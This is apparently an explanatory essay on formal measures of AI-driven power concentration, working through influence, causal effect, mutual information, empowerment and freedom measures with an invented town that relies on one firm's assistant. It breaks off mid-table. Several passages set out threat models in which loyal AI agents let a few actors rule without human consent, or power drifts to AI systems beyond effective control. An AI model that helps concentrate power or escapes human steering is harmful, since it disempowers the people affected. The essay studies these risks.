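# Measuring how AI concentrates power: formal definitions of influence, freedom and equality of power

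## What concentration of power means and how it might be measured

Power is concentrated when a few actors decide matters that affect many people, who can do little to change the result. Absolute monarchies, juntas and monopolies are familiar examples, and many researchers now expect artificial intelligence to add to them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the outcome that worries them most, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order then entrenches itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Applying this definition requires specifying how much power is enough and how much a person has to lose before the loss is severe. Someone who wants to test a particular AI system for this risk, before or after its release, therefore needs a definition of power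 that yields a number.

The argument for expecting AI to concentrate power begins with labour, because large projects used to need many workers, whom leaders had to persuade or pay. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. A post with the same title on the forum LessWrong applies the point to force, because soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall, whereas AI agents could be far more loyal. If machines do the work, whoever commands them has less need to bargain with anybody, and income moves from wages to capital.

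A few firms run the leading AI systems, and many people take advice from them. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the world's AI assistant market in May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent, according to Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34 per cent of US adults said they use chatbots for health reasons, and 15 per cent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Whoever changes the advice a chatbot gives influences everyone who relies on it at once, and the effect on each person can be tiny. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that a party able to sway each member of an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of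 a per cent would have very little power over any one voter but a great deal over the election.

It may not turn out this way. ChatGPT, the market leader, has lost share since December 2024, when it held 65.3 per cent. In the model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), industry concentration does not move in a single direction as AI spreads. 80,000 Hours lists forces that could spread power out, including strong competition that gives everyone access to equally good systems. Market share data alone can't settle the dispute, though, because a market share is a resource and the dispute is about influence.

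### Resources and influence

Most published figures on concentration count what somebody owns or sells. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Such counts are easy to follow over time, and they bear on power because nobody can run a large model without chips. But they depend heavily on what one decides to count. Sensor Tower's 46.4 per cent is a share of monthly users, whereas ChatGPT's share of visits across six chatbots was more than 81 per cent in September 2026, according to an estimate from the firm Graphite in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

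The gap is wider in hardware supply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business ties between companies and scored each part of the industry on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squared shares and equals 1 when one actor holds everything. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part, at 0.054. If a single firm held 83 per cent of a market, the index for that market would be at least 0.69.

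Even an accurate count of an actor's resources would not measure its influence, which is the degree to which an outcome would differ if the actor behaved differently. A rich actor can have no influence. Suppose two people own 51 and 49 per cent of a company's shares, and decisions require a simple majority. The minority owner cannot change the result with her vote, even if she is a billionaire. If three people instead own 49, 49 and 2 per cent, the smallest owner decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. Any two of the three make a majority, so all three have the same position under the voting rules.

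The billionaire could try to gain influence another way, by buying her partner out or hiring a better lawyer, but nobody can tell from her bank balance whether that would work. Resources of one kind often convert badly into power of another. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of a powerful FBI official, who may struggle to become very rich or famous. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats economists' warning that concentration is not in itself a reliable measure of market power, because what matters is why it rose. A review of network measures, *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), finds that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index does not capture an actor's position in a network or the coalitions it can join, which are what the 2 per cent owner's power consists of.

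An index of this kind can still be useful if it is applied to something better than resources. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies the same sum of squares to shares of voting power. An analyst must first compute these shares from the rules of the vote, rather than look them up like market shares.

### Power, freedom and domination

"Power" covers at least two ideas. "Power to" is the ability to bring something about. "Power over" is a relation in which one party can get another to do what the other would not otherwise do, by changing how well the other's life goes, adding or removing options, or influencing beliefs and desires. AI can increase both. When a chatbot explains a tenancy agreement to someone who can't afford a solicitor, it increases that person's power to act, while the company that decides what the chatbot tells a million tenants gains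 power over them. Lazar grades "power over" by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over).

In *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, the economists Basteck and Lojkine (2025) define both freedom and power in terms of influence. A person's freedom is her influence on the outcomes that matter to her, and her power over other people is her influence on the outcomes that matter to them. Freedom in this sense means control, which differs from getting what one wants. A citizen without a vote whose opinions happen to match the majority's gets the laws she likes but has no control over them. Definitions of power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes, such as the one Stead and Hobbs adopt from the sociologist Max Weber, therefore work only if "ability" implies that the person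 would still have got her way had she wanted something else. A record of satisfied wishes cannot show this.

A measure of a person's control over their life doesn't show whether someone else could take that control away. A slave whose kindly master lets him choose his work, his meals and his company controls a good deal of his life on an ordinary day, but only as long as the master's mood lasts. He has almost no freedom from influence, which is the degree to which no other party could change a person's outcomes, whether or not it tries. Republican philosophers, most notably Philip Pettit, call his condition domination: being subject to another's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not it is used. A judge can also upend a defendant's life, but laws and a court of appeal check the judge's power. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI and finds the danger already present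 in advertising and social media algorithms, which can shape behaviour below the level of awareness while users have little power over the algorithms in return. Turning domination into a formal quantity requires extra assumptions about what counts as a check.

Two technical terms help explain where influence comes from. A game form describes who can do what and which outcomes follow, leaving out anyone's preferences. A policy is a rule that says what an actor does in each situation. In the company with three owners, the share register and the majority rule make up the game form, and "Always vote with the founder" is a policy. If the 2 per cent owner adopts that policy and the founder holds one of the large stakes, the founder wins every vote and the other large owner's influence drops to zero, even though no shares have changed hands.

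Theorists disagree about whether a measure of power should take people's preferences into account. One tradition uses only the game form, on the ground that power should not depend on what people want. Basteck and Lojkine instead measure what an actor can change given the others' actual preferences. The choice matters a great deal for AI. An assistant that advises voters changes how people act under existing ballots, constitutions and property rights, but leaves those rules as they are, so a measure based only on the game form will show no change.

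### Toward a few, toward machines, away from everyone

People worry about different ways AI could shift power. In one, power moves toward a few people. For example, a head of state who once depended on generals and senior officials might rule through loyal AI systems instead, and would then no longer depend on people who could remove him.

Power can also move toward AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen without a coup or a sudden leap in capability. It holds that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces human labour, these systems depend less on people, which also makes them harder for people to steer. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason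 to listen to its citizens, and firms that grow rich on AI can press both state and culture to permit more of it. The paper distinguishes two possible outcomes: relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but steer less and less, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs.

Whether a machine can hold power is open to dispute. Lazar proposes that a system holds power if it can substantially affect someone, it could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He thinks chatbots already meet these conditions. The last condition seems doubtful for a product that its maker can retrain or withdraw, but much more plausible for a large population of agents working faster than anyone can check.

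In the remaining kind of shift, everyone loses power and nobody gains it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. If so, each manager hands decisions over to AI, and none could change the direction of the economy by refusing. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models respond to users who want to shift power, makes the same distinction on a small scale. It distinguishes between requests to take power from someone and requests that would strip someone of power without the user gaining any.

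A measure built for one of these shifts can miss the others completely. For example, a measure of inequality in power between people will detect a dictator, but not a world in which every human has lost the same amount of power, because people there are still equal.

### A town of five residents

A small invented case makes the candidate measures easier to compare. Five residents of a town each choose their own clinic, A or B. They also vote on a town matter with two options, also labelled A and B, and the majority wins. One firm's AI assistant advises all five. The firm picks the recommendation for each decision, and everyone hears the same recommendation on the town matter. Each resident follows the advice with probability ε, the reliance rate, and otherwise acts on a personal wish, which is equally likely to be A or B. Each resident's wishes and reliance on the advice are independent of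 the other residents'.

Each resident's choice of clinic affects only that resident, while the vote binds everyone, so the town contains both freedom and power over others. The assistant has no effect when ε = 0, but when ε = 1 the firm runs the town, even though every resident still has a vote and a free choice of clinic.

Real people already do versions of both things. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He is still unusual. In October 2026, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported that 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

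Asking for advice also doesn't mean following it. Johnson's chatbot told him that it shouldn't say how to vote and offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A researcher interviewed by NPR suspected that such tools mostly strengthen a user's existing leanings. In the invented town, residents' wishes are independent of the assistant's advice, and a resident who follows the assistant would have done so whatever it recommended. These assumptions make ε easy to reason about but harder to estimate from a survey.

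### What a measure has to specify

Measuring power in this town requires specifying whose influence is being measured, over what, and compared with which alternative. The influence might be that of the firm, one resident, or several residents acting together. Three residents who agree can always carry the vote, even though any one of them may be unable to change it, so a group's influence need not equal the sum of its members' influence. The influence might be over a resident's own choice of clinic, her neighbour's choice, or the town's vote. The firm may have the same influence over each resident's choice of clinic but a quite different influence over the vote.

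The alternative is the easiest of these to leave unstated. A firm that recommends A can be compared with the same firm recommending B, with the same firm staying silent, or with a town that has no such firm. If a rival with an identical assistant and identical advice would immediately replace it, the firm's existence makes no difference to the town, but its choice of what to recommend makes a large one. Both claims are correct because they compare the firm with different alternatives.

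No standard measure settles these choices. Economics has a rich theory of power in voting committees and a separate one of freedom of choice, but Basteck and Lojkine observe that no unified theory connects them. *The AI Power Disparity Index* argues that no existing index tracks how AI shifts power, and proposes a composite indicator. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* is funding a team to develop a separate risk index.

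The existing calculations measure different things. Martorell and colleagues count how often models refuse a request, which doesn't directly measure who ends up with power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) scores each person's power and combines the scores so that a transfer from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, which therefore includes a judgement about fairness. The result depends on such choices even in a town this small. All five residents have the same reliance rate, so a measure that compares them only with one another will show perfect equality at every value of ε, including the value at which the firm decides everything.

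## Measuring one actor's influence over an outcome

Comparing the residents with one another leaves out the firm, so the firm's influence needs a separate measure. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined the amount of A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not.

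In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely and the chance stays the same, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M is negative when a request makes the requested act less likely, as with a boy who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. William Riker pointed out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) that negative power is still usable, because a father who knows his son acts out of spite can get him to go swimming by asking him to mow. The size of M therefore matters more than its sign when measuring influence.

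M describes one act and one response, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine it with the number of people affected or the range of things they do. He could get ten students to a Friday exam almost without fail, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought nobody could say who had more power without first deciding how to compare the two groups. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. M doesn't capture this difference, because it can be 0.8 for each user in both cases.

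### What power costs

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) objected that measuring power only by its effects leaves out its costs. Actor A incurs costs to acquire or use power over actor B. Harsanyi called B's cost of refusing to comply the strength of A's power.

Two versions of the town could both have a reliance rate of 0.8. In the first, residents follow the assistant because comparing clinics is a chore, and in the second, because their insurer won't pay for any clinic it didn't recommend. M is the same in both, but the firm's power in Harsanyi's sense is much stronger in the second, where residents who refuse the recommendation must pay the whole bill. The firm's own costs can vary just as much. It might change everyone's recommendation by editing one line of instructions, or it might have to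 send a canvasser to every home.

Riker thought that adding costs left Dahl's basic theory unchanged, and he seems to be right on the narrow question of how far an outcome depends on an actor. Costs matter more for predicting whether the actor will use its influence. It is probably best to report costs alongside M, just as the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* lists the strength, costs, amount and scope of power as separate parts of a description.

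Dahl required a positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection to the person influenced. In *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968), Jack Nagel argued that these conditions exclude influence that works through anticipated reactions or the manipulation of information. The influence of an assistant that leaves clinic B out of its answer might therefore not be counted. The remedy is to treat silence and omission as actions and compare them like any others.

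### Correlation and intervention

Dahl defined M with ordinary conditional probabilities and avoided the word "cause", which caused a problem when he applied the measure to data. With two colleagues, he used votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 US senators by how much the Senate's chance of passing a bill varied with each senator's position. They had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the final roll calls instead. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", a senator who guesses what the majority will do and votes with it, would then rank highest, even though the Senate is influencing him.

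A chatbot can also be a chameleon. Suppose the assistant perfectly predicts which clinic each resident already wants and recommends that one, but ε = 0, so everyone ignores the recommendations. Every resident still goes to the recommended clinic. An analyst with only the chat logs and clinic records would calculate M = 1, even though the firm has no influence.

The way out is to ask what would happen if somebody set the recommendation by hand. A causal model lists the variables in a situation and gives a rule for how each depends on its direct causes. An intervention replaces one of those rules with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y after an intervention sets X to x. This need not equal the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | x) when X and Y have a common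 cause, such as the resident's wish in the chameleon case. Dahl's measure becomes

M = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

which statisticians call the average causal effect.

If the firm picks the chameleon's recommendations by tossing a coin, the residents who ignore it keep choosing as before and M falls to 0. With ε = 0.8, the observed difference would still be 1, but the causal difference would be 0.8. A firm can run this test on its own users by randomising what it recommends. Outsiders who have only logs usually can't measure the causal difference unless they know enough about why the assistant made its recommendations.

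### Causes that hide each other

Even with interventions, M can miss influence because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Suppose a resident consults two assistants from different firms and goes to clinic A if either recommends it, and both do. If one firm switched its recommendation to B, she would still go to A because of the other, so M is 0 for each firm. Yet the two firms together decide where she goes, because she would go to B if both switched.

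More generally, if the other firm recommends A with probability q, each firm's influence is 1 − q, which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.01 when q is 0.99. An auditor who tests the two assistants separately could therefore find that neither has much influence and conclude that the resident is making up her own mind. The auditor also has to vary both recommendations together, which is especially important if the firms have the same owner or buy the same underlying model.

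Averaging can hide influence in another way. Some staircase lights have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch always changes the light. If the upstairs switch is equally likely to be in either position, the light is on half the time whatever the position of the downstairs switch, so M for the downstairs switch is 0. Janzing and colleagues use a case with the same logic to reject the average causal effect as a general measure of causal strength. Their alternative compares the joint distribution of all the variables before and after cutting the causal link, and it assigns the switch at least 1 bit of influence. A simpler fix is to calculate M separately for each position of the upstairs switch, which gives 1 for one position and −1 for the other.

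Riker compared five formal definitions of power and traced their differences to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is a recipe, something a person can do to produce an effect while everything else stays the same. In the second, a cause is a necessary and sufficient condition, which includes everything the outcome required. Dahl's measure is closer to the first idea. It suits a regulator who wants to know what one firm could change, but it does not divide responsibility for an outcome among everyone who contributed to it.

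### Total variation distance

M also needs the analyst to pick a response in advance. Suppose the town had three clinics, and a change in the firm's policy moved residents from B to C. M for the response "goes to A" would be 0. Total variation distance avoids this by taking the largest difference in probability that two policies make to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

An actor's influence over an outcome can be measured as the largest total variation distance between the outcome distributions of any two policies open to it. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. For example, if one policy sends residents to A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the distance between them is 0.4.

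With two clinics, the probability of A determines the probability of B, so total variation distance equals the absolute value of M. At ε = 0.8, a resident who hears "A" follows the advice with probability 0.8 and otherwise acts on her own wish, which is A half the time. She therefore goes to A with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If she hears "B", she goes to A with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The difference is 0.8, which equals the reliance rate ε.

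The distance counts every difference in probability equally, whatever is at stake. Steering someone between two identical clinics scores as high as steering her between a good clinic and a dangerous one. The distance also cannot exceed 1, so when ε = 1 the firm scores 1 for its influence over a single resident's choice and 1 for its influence over all five choices taken together.

### Mutual information

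Information theory offers a measure that keeps growing with the number of decisions. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has 0. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable, X, reduces the entropy of another, Y: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Let the firm recommend A or B with equal probability. Before anyone knows the advice, the resident is equally likely to choose either clinic, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, she goes to the other clinic with probability 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is

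H(Y | X) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The mutual information between advice and choice is therefore about 0.53 bits. Because the firm sets its advice independently of the resident's wishes, this figure reflects influence and not a common cause. For the chameleon, the mutual information would be one bit, but all of it would reflect correlation without influence.

The numbers 0.8 and 0.53 both measure the firm's influence over the resident, but in different units. The firm can change a probability by 0.8, and its advice removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about her choice. Somebody who guesses that she followed the recommendation will be right 90 per cent of the time, but a one in ten chance of being wrong still leaves nearly half a bit of uncertainty.

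The two measures also shrink at different rates as reliance falls:

| Reliance rate ε | Dahl's difference | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00007 |

When reliance ε is small, mutual information is roughly 0.72 × ε² bits, so cutting reliance tenfold cuts the information a hundredfold. Mutual information can therefore understate the influence of AI, where the worry is often a tiny effect on each of many people. An assistant with ε = 0.01 and a million users can change the expected number who go to clinic A by 10,000, even though the mutual information is only about 0.00007 bits per user.

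Influence also weakens as it passes from person to person. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) treats the influence of one voter on another as a binary symmetric channel, which flips a yes or no with a fixed probability. The channel's capacity falls as the chain of voters gets longer or noisier. The clinic calculation has the same structure. If a neighbour who never uses the assistant copied the resident's choice of clinic with probability 0.8, and otherwise followed their own wish, equally likely to be for either clinic, the firm's M over the neighbour would be 0.64 and the mutual information about 0.32 bits.

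Mutual information depends on what the actor usually does, as well as on what it could do. If the firm recommended A 99 per cent of the time, mutual information would drop from 0.53 bits to about 0.025. If it always recommended A, mutual information would be 0, because advice that never varies carries no information. A firm that sent everyone to its own clinic would therefore appear to have no influence by this measure, although M would still be 0.8.

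### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure in 2005 that removes this dependence on habit. They called it empowerment, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as how much control or influence an agent has. It is the most mutual information an actor could achieve between its actions and what follows, if it were free to choose how often to take each action:

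𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Here A is the action, S is the resulting state and p(a) is the probability of each action. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. In the clinic example, recommending option A and option B equally often gives the maximum, so the firm's empowerment over one choice is 0.53 bits even if it only ever recommends option A.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that the calculation uses interventions, as the average causal effect does, and measures only potential influence. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the actor can reach. In one of the earliest examples, an agent in a maze could step in four directions or stay put. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but on an open grid these lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Walls reduce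 the number of reachable squares, and empowerment is even lower in a dead end. The original version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* prefers a later version in which the actor can respond to what happens, which is closer to how a chatbot conversation works.

Janzing and colleagues prefer ordinary mutual information, partly because capacity can depend on actions the actor rarely or never takes, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. But those rare actions are often what matters most to someone worried about concentrated power, so the better response to sparse data is to run experiments.

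The original definition of empowerment measures the channel from an actor's actions to its own sensors, so it counts only effects the actor can perceive. A firm that kept no record of where residents went would have zero empowerment over their choice of clinic, however many it sent to clinic A. To measure power over other people, S has to be what happens to them, whether or not the firm can see it.

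Empowerment also counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three moves and one of four possible goals. A robot can let the person reach the goals, or it can block them and let the person play with an unrelated board of seven switches. At each move the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. Letting the person reach the goals gives only 3.70 bits, so a robot told to maximise the person's empowerment would offer the switchboard instead.

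A firm can also have more bits of influence over a trivial outcome than over an important one. An assistant that chooses among 512 greetings has 9 bits of influence over a resident's screen, while complete control over which of two clinics she attends is only 1 bit. The analyst has to decide which outcomes matter before calculating anything, because the formula doesn't determine this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes the related criticism that empowerment has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals.

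Information measures also do not capture whether an action produces the intended result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues 90 per cent of the time, and then swap the outcomes so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The mutual information between the person's goal and the outcome is 0.9 bits in both cases, although after the swap the person never succeeds. A firm that knew about such a swap could recommend the opposite of what it wanted, but the problem is more serious for a resident trying to run her own life.

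### Choosing the baseline

The clinic example shows how much the choice of alternative can change the result. Suppose the firm recommends A at ε = 0.8, so a resident goes there with probability 0.9:

| Compared with | Probability of clinic A | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same firm recommending B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| No assistant | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A rival, equally trusted, recommending A | 0.9 | 0 |
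| A rival, equally trusted, recommending B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Last year's assistant, with ε = 0.6, recommending A | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Dahl met this problem when studying the Senate. A senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. Doing nothing is the natural baseline, but roll calls don't show who did nothing. Dahl noticed that the baseline cancels if one adds the amount that working for a bill raises its probability of passage to the amount that working against it lowers that probability. The sum is the probability of passage with the senator's support minus the probability with the senator's opposition. Likewise, in the town, moving from silence to A adds 0.4 and moving from B to silence adds another 0.4, for a total of 0.8.

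The total doesn't show how unequal its parts are. Suppose residents would choose A 90 per cent of the time without advice. Recommending A then raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.98, and recommending B lowers it to 0.18. The full range is still 0.8, but 0.72 of it comes from the firm's ability to turn people away from A.

The right baseline depends on the decision being made. A town council considering a ban on the assistant should compare it with no assistant. A competition authority needs to compare it with the rival, which means predicting what the rival would recommend and how many residents would trust it. Measuring the firm's power over the choice requires comparing the policies the firm could adopt.

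Using last year's assistant as the baseline is convenient because the data are usually available, but it can hide influence that builds up slowly. If the firm always recommends A and the reliance rate rises by 0.1 a year from 0 to 0.8, each annual comparison would show the probability of choosing A rising by only 0.05. After eight years, that probability would be 0.4 higher than without an assistant, and the firm could change it by 0.8 by switching its recommendation.

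## Freedom as control over one's own outcomes

The firm's influence over a resident's choice of clinic can grow even while both clinics stay open and she is allowed to use either. To work out what she has lost, we need to measure her own influence over which clinic she ends up at. Economists have proposed several such measures, the simplest of which counts her options.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) sought to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, starting from three conditions that are hard to object to. The first, as van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, is that any two single-option sets offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

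Only counting the options satisfies these conditions. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only by bus, so they are equally free. If both also get a bicycle, the last condition says they remain equally free, so {train, bicycle} ties with {bus, bicycle}. Swapping options one at a time shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and a larger set always offers more than a smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting rule "naive".

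They also gave a counterexample, which Basteck and Lojkine repeat. Someone who can already drive a blue car gains little when a red car becomes available, but if we only count her options, she gains as much as she would from a new railway. The problem is the last condition, which ignores how similar the new option is to those she already has. By the same count, a chatbot that offers twenty insurance plans differing only in name gives its user twenty options.

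Basteck and Lojkine propose treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them whatever preferences she might turn out to have. This solves the problem with the insurance plans. It helps less with the cars, because anyone who might conceivably prefer red, even slightly, is still counted as having two full options.

### Options that depend on other people

Counting options is an even less reliable measure of freedom when people affect each other. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006) describes a man who walks in the forest every weekend. A new law then lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still go for a walk, but a hunter might shoot him. The law has arguably made him less free, even though it removed none of his options.

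According to *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021), the economist Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1994 how general this problem is. What each person can get depends on what others choose, so nobody has a fixed set of options to count. Even in a simple exchange economy, a woman with apples can get pears only if somebody with pears wants apples.

One response is to hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and ask what the person could then achieve. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) illustrates this with a bicycle. If I own it, I can choose where to ride. If a community shares it and somebody else has it a third of the time, choosing a destination gives me a two-thirds chance of getting there and a one-third chance of staying at home. People may want to ride it only a sixth of the time, but keep it in their rooms in case they need it later. My freedom then depends on the rule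 that everyone may use the bicycle, on other people's habits, and on their guesses about mine.

Others use only the rules of the game. Bervoets compares game forms from one person's point of view, either by the best outcome she could reach or by the best outcome she can guarantee whatever the others do. The law doesn't change the walker's best possible outcome, because the neighbours might not hunt. But it worsens the best outcome he can guarantee, since he can now be sure of his safety only by staying at home.

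Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, measures the freedom to do a particular thing as the probability that no group of people prevents it. He refers to groups because a person can be unfree even when no individual is stopping them. For example, if a woman needs the consent of at least two of three colleagues and all three refuse, one colleague changing their mind would not free her. If each colleague instead consents independently with probability one half, her freedom to act is 0.5.

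None of these rule-based measures captures the effect of the assistant in the town, because a resident can guarantee herself either clinic by ignoring the advice, and nobody prevents her from going. Braham also deliberately excludes mental obstacles, including lack of awareness, so an assistant that never mentions clinic B leaves her freedom to go there at 1.

### Freedom as mutual information

Rommeswinkel's answer uses both the rules and people's behaviour. He imagines a policy maker who must choose between institutions without knowing which position anyone will occupy in them. She knows the rules and how often people in each role adopt each strategy (game theory's word for a policy), but not their preferences. A person's freedom is the mutual information between that person's strategy and that person's outcome. This is the same quantity as the firm's influence in the clinic example, with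 the person's strategy in place of the firm's advice.

He derives the measure from six axioms about how the policy maker ranks institutions. Four are fairly standard requirements of consistency, and the other two do most of the work:

- **Strategy Independence.** Suppose the policy maker learns that genes, and not choice, decide whether people avoid bitter vegetables. She may conclude that people have less freedom than she thought. How much less must not depend on whether genes also decide who smokes.
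- **Subprocess Monotonicity.** Improving one part of an interaction improves the whole, provided that the outcomes in that part can't also arise elsewhere. Without the proviso, a policy maker who disliked smoking could "improve" a choice between smoking and not smoking by replacing the first branch with the second, which would leave a choice between not smoking and not smoking.

A policy maker who accepts all six axioms must value an institution by adding up, over all persons i,

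Uᵢ = E[vᵢ(outcome)] + dᵢ × I(strategy; outcome),

where vᵢ is how good she thinks each outcome is for that person and dᵢ is the weight she gives to that person's freedom. The theorem settles the form of the freedom term but not its weight, which could be zero or even negative.

The formula for freedom uses mutual information because freedom has to add up across the stages of a decision. Suppose a commuter walks or takes the bus with equal probability, and on the bus sits or stands with equal probability. Her first choice contributes 1 bit and her second contributes 1 bit half the time, so her total is 1.5 bits. Entropy adds up this way, and the axioms rule out formulas that don't.

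If a person controls her outcome completely, knowing her strategy removes all uncertainty about it, so the measure equals the entropy of her outcomes. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed this entropy as a measure of freedom in 1996. If people use four options equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If they use one option 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, it is 0.24 bits. Counting the options gives four in both cases. When people use all the options equally often, entropy is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks sets of options the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count.

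### The Montgomery buses

Rommeswinkel applies the measure to a simplified model of the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A passenger decides whether to walk to work or take the bus. The driver may drive past her or stop. If he stops, he later tells her to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can stand for the rest of the ride or refuse. If she refuses, the driver either lets her stay seated or calls the police, in which case she goes to jail and loses her job.

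The law did not oblige any passenger to give up a seat to another. An analyst who considered only the legal rules would therefore conclude that a black passenger could sit or stand as she liked, and would overlook that drivers drove past and called the police. An analyst who listed every possible action would include these, but also things nobody did, such as building a vehicle of one's own. Refusing to stand would be listed as just another option. Rosa Parks refused on 1 December 1955, but only a handful of women ever did, because of the consequences.

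Rommeswinkel gives a formula without figures, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose half the passengers are black and half are white. One in a hundred black passengers refuses to stand and goes to jail, while half the white passengers choose to give up their seats. Taken separately, black passengers have 0.08 bits of freedom and white passengers have 1 bit. The role of passenger as a whole has 0.35 bits, well below the two groups' average of 0.54. Someone who doesn't yet know her race might plan to stand if she is black and sit if she is white, so the chance of birth would decide which she does. The measure subtracts the part due to that chance, which seems right for a policy maker who objects to discrimination.

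The freedom term is also neutral about what the outcomes are like, as Rommeswinkel accepts. If one in ten black passengers refused and the police arrested all who did, the figure for black passengers would rise from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. They would more often be using their control over whether they go to jail, but few people would call this a nearly sixfold gain in freedom. The policy maker's valuation of outcomes, v, has to account for how bad jail is.

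### The resident's choice of clinic

In the town, a resident's wish plays the part of her strategy. When ε = 0 she always goes to the clinic she wants, and because she is equally likely to want either, her control is 1 bit. Now let ε = 0.8 and let the firm recommend A or B at random. She acts on her wish 20 per cent of the time and follows the advice 80 per cent of the time, and half of that advice happens to match her wish. She therefore gets the clinic she wanted with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and her control is

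1 − (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

| Reliance rate ε | Chance she gets the clinic she wants | Resident's control, in bits | Firm's influence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
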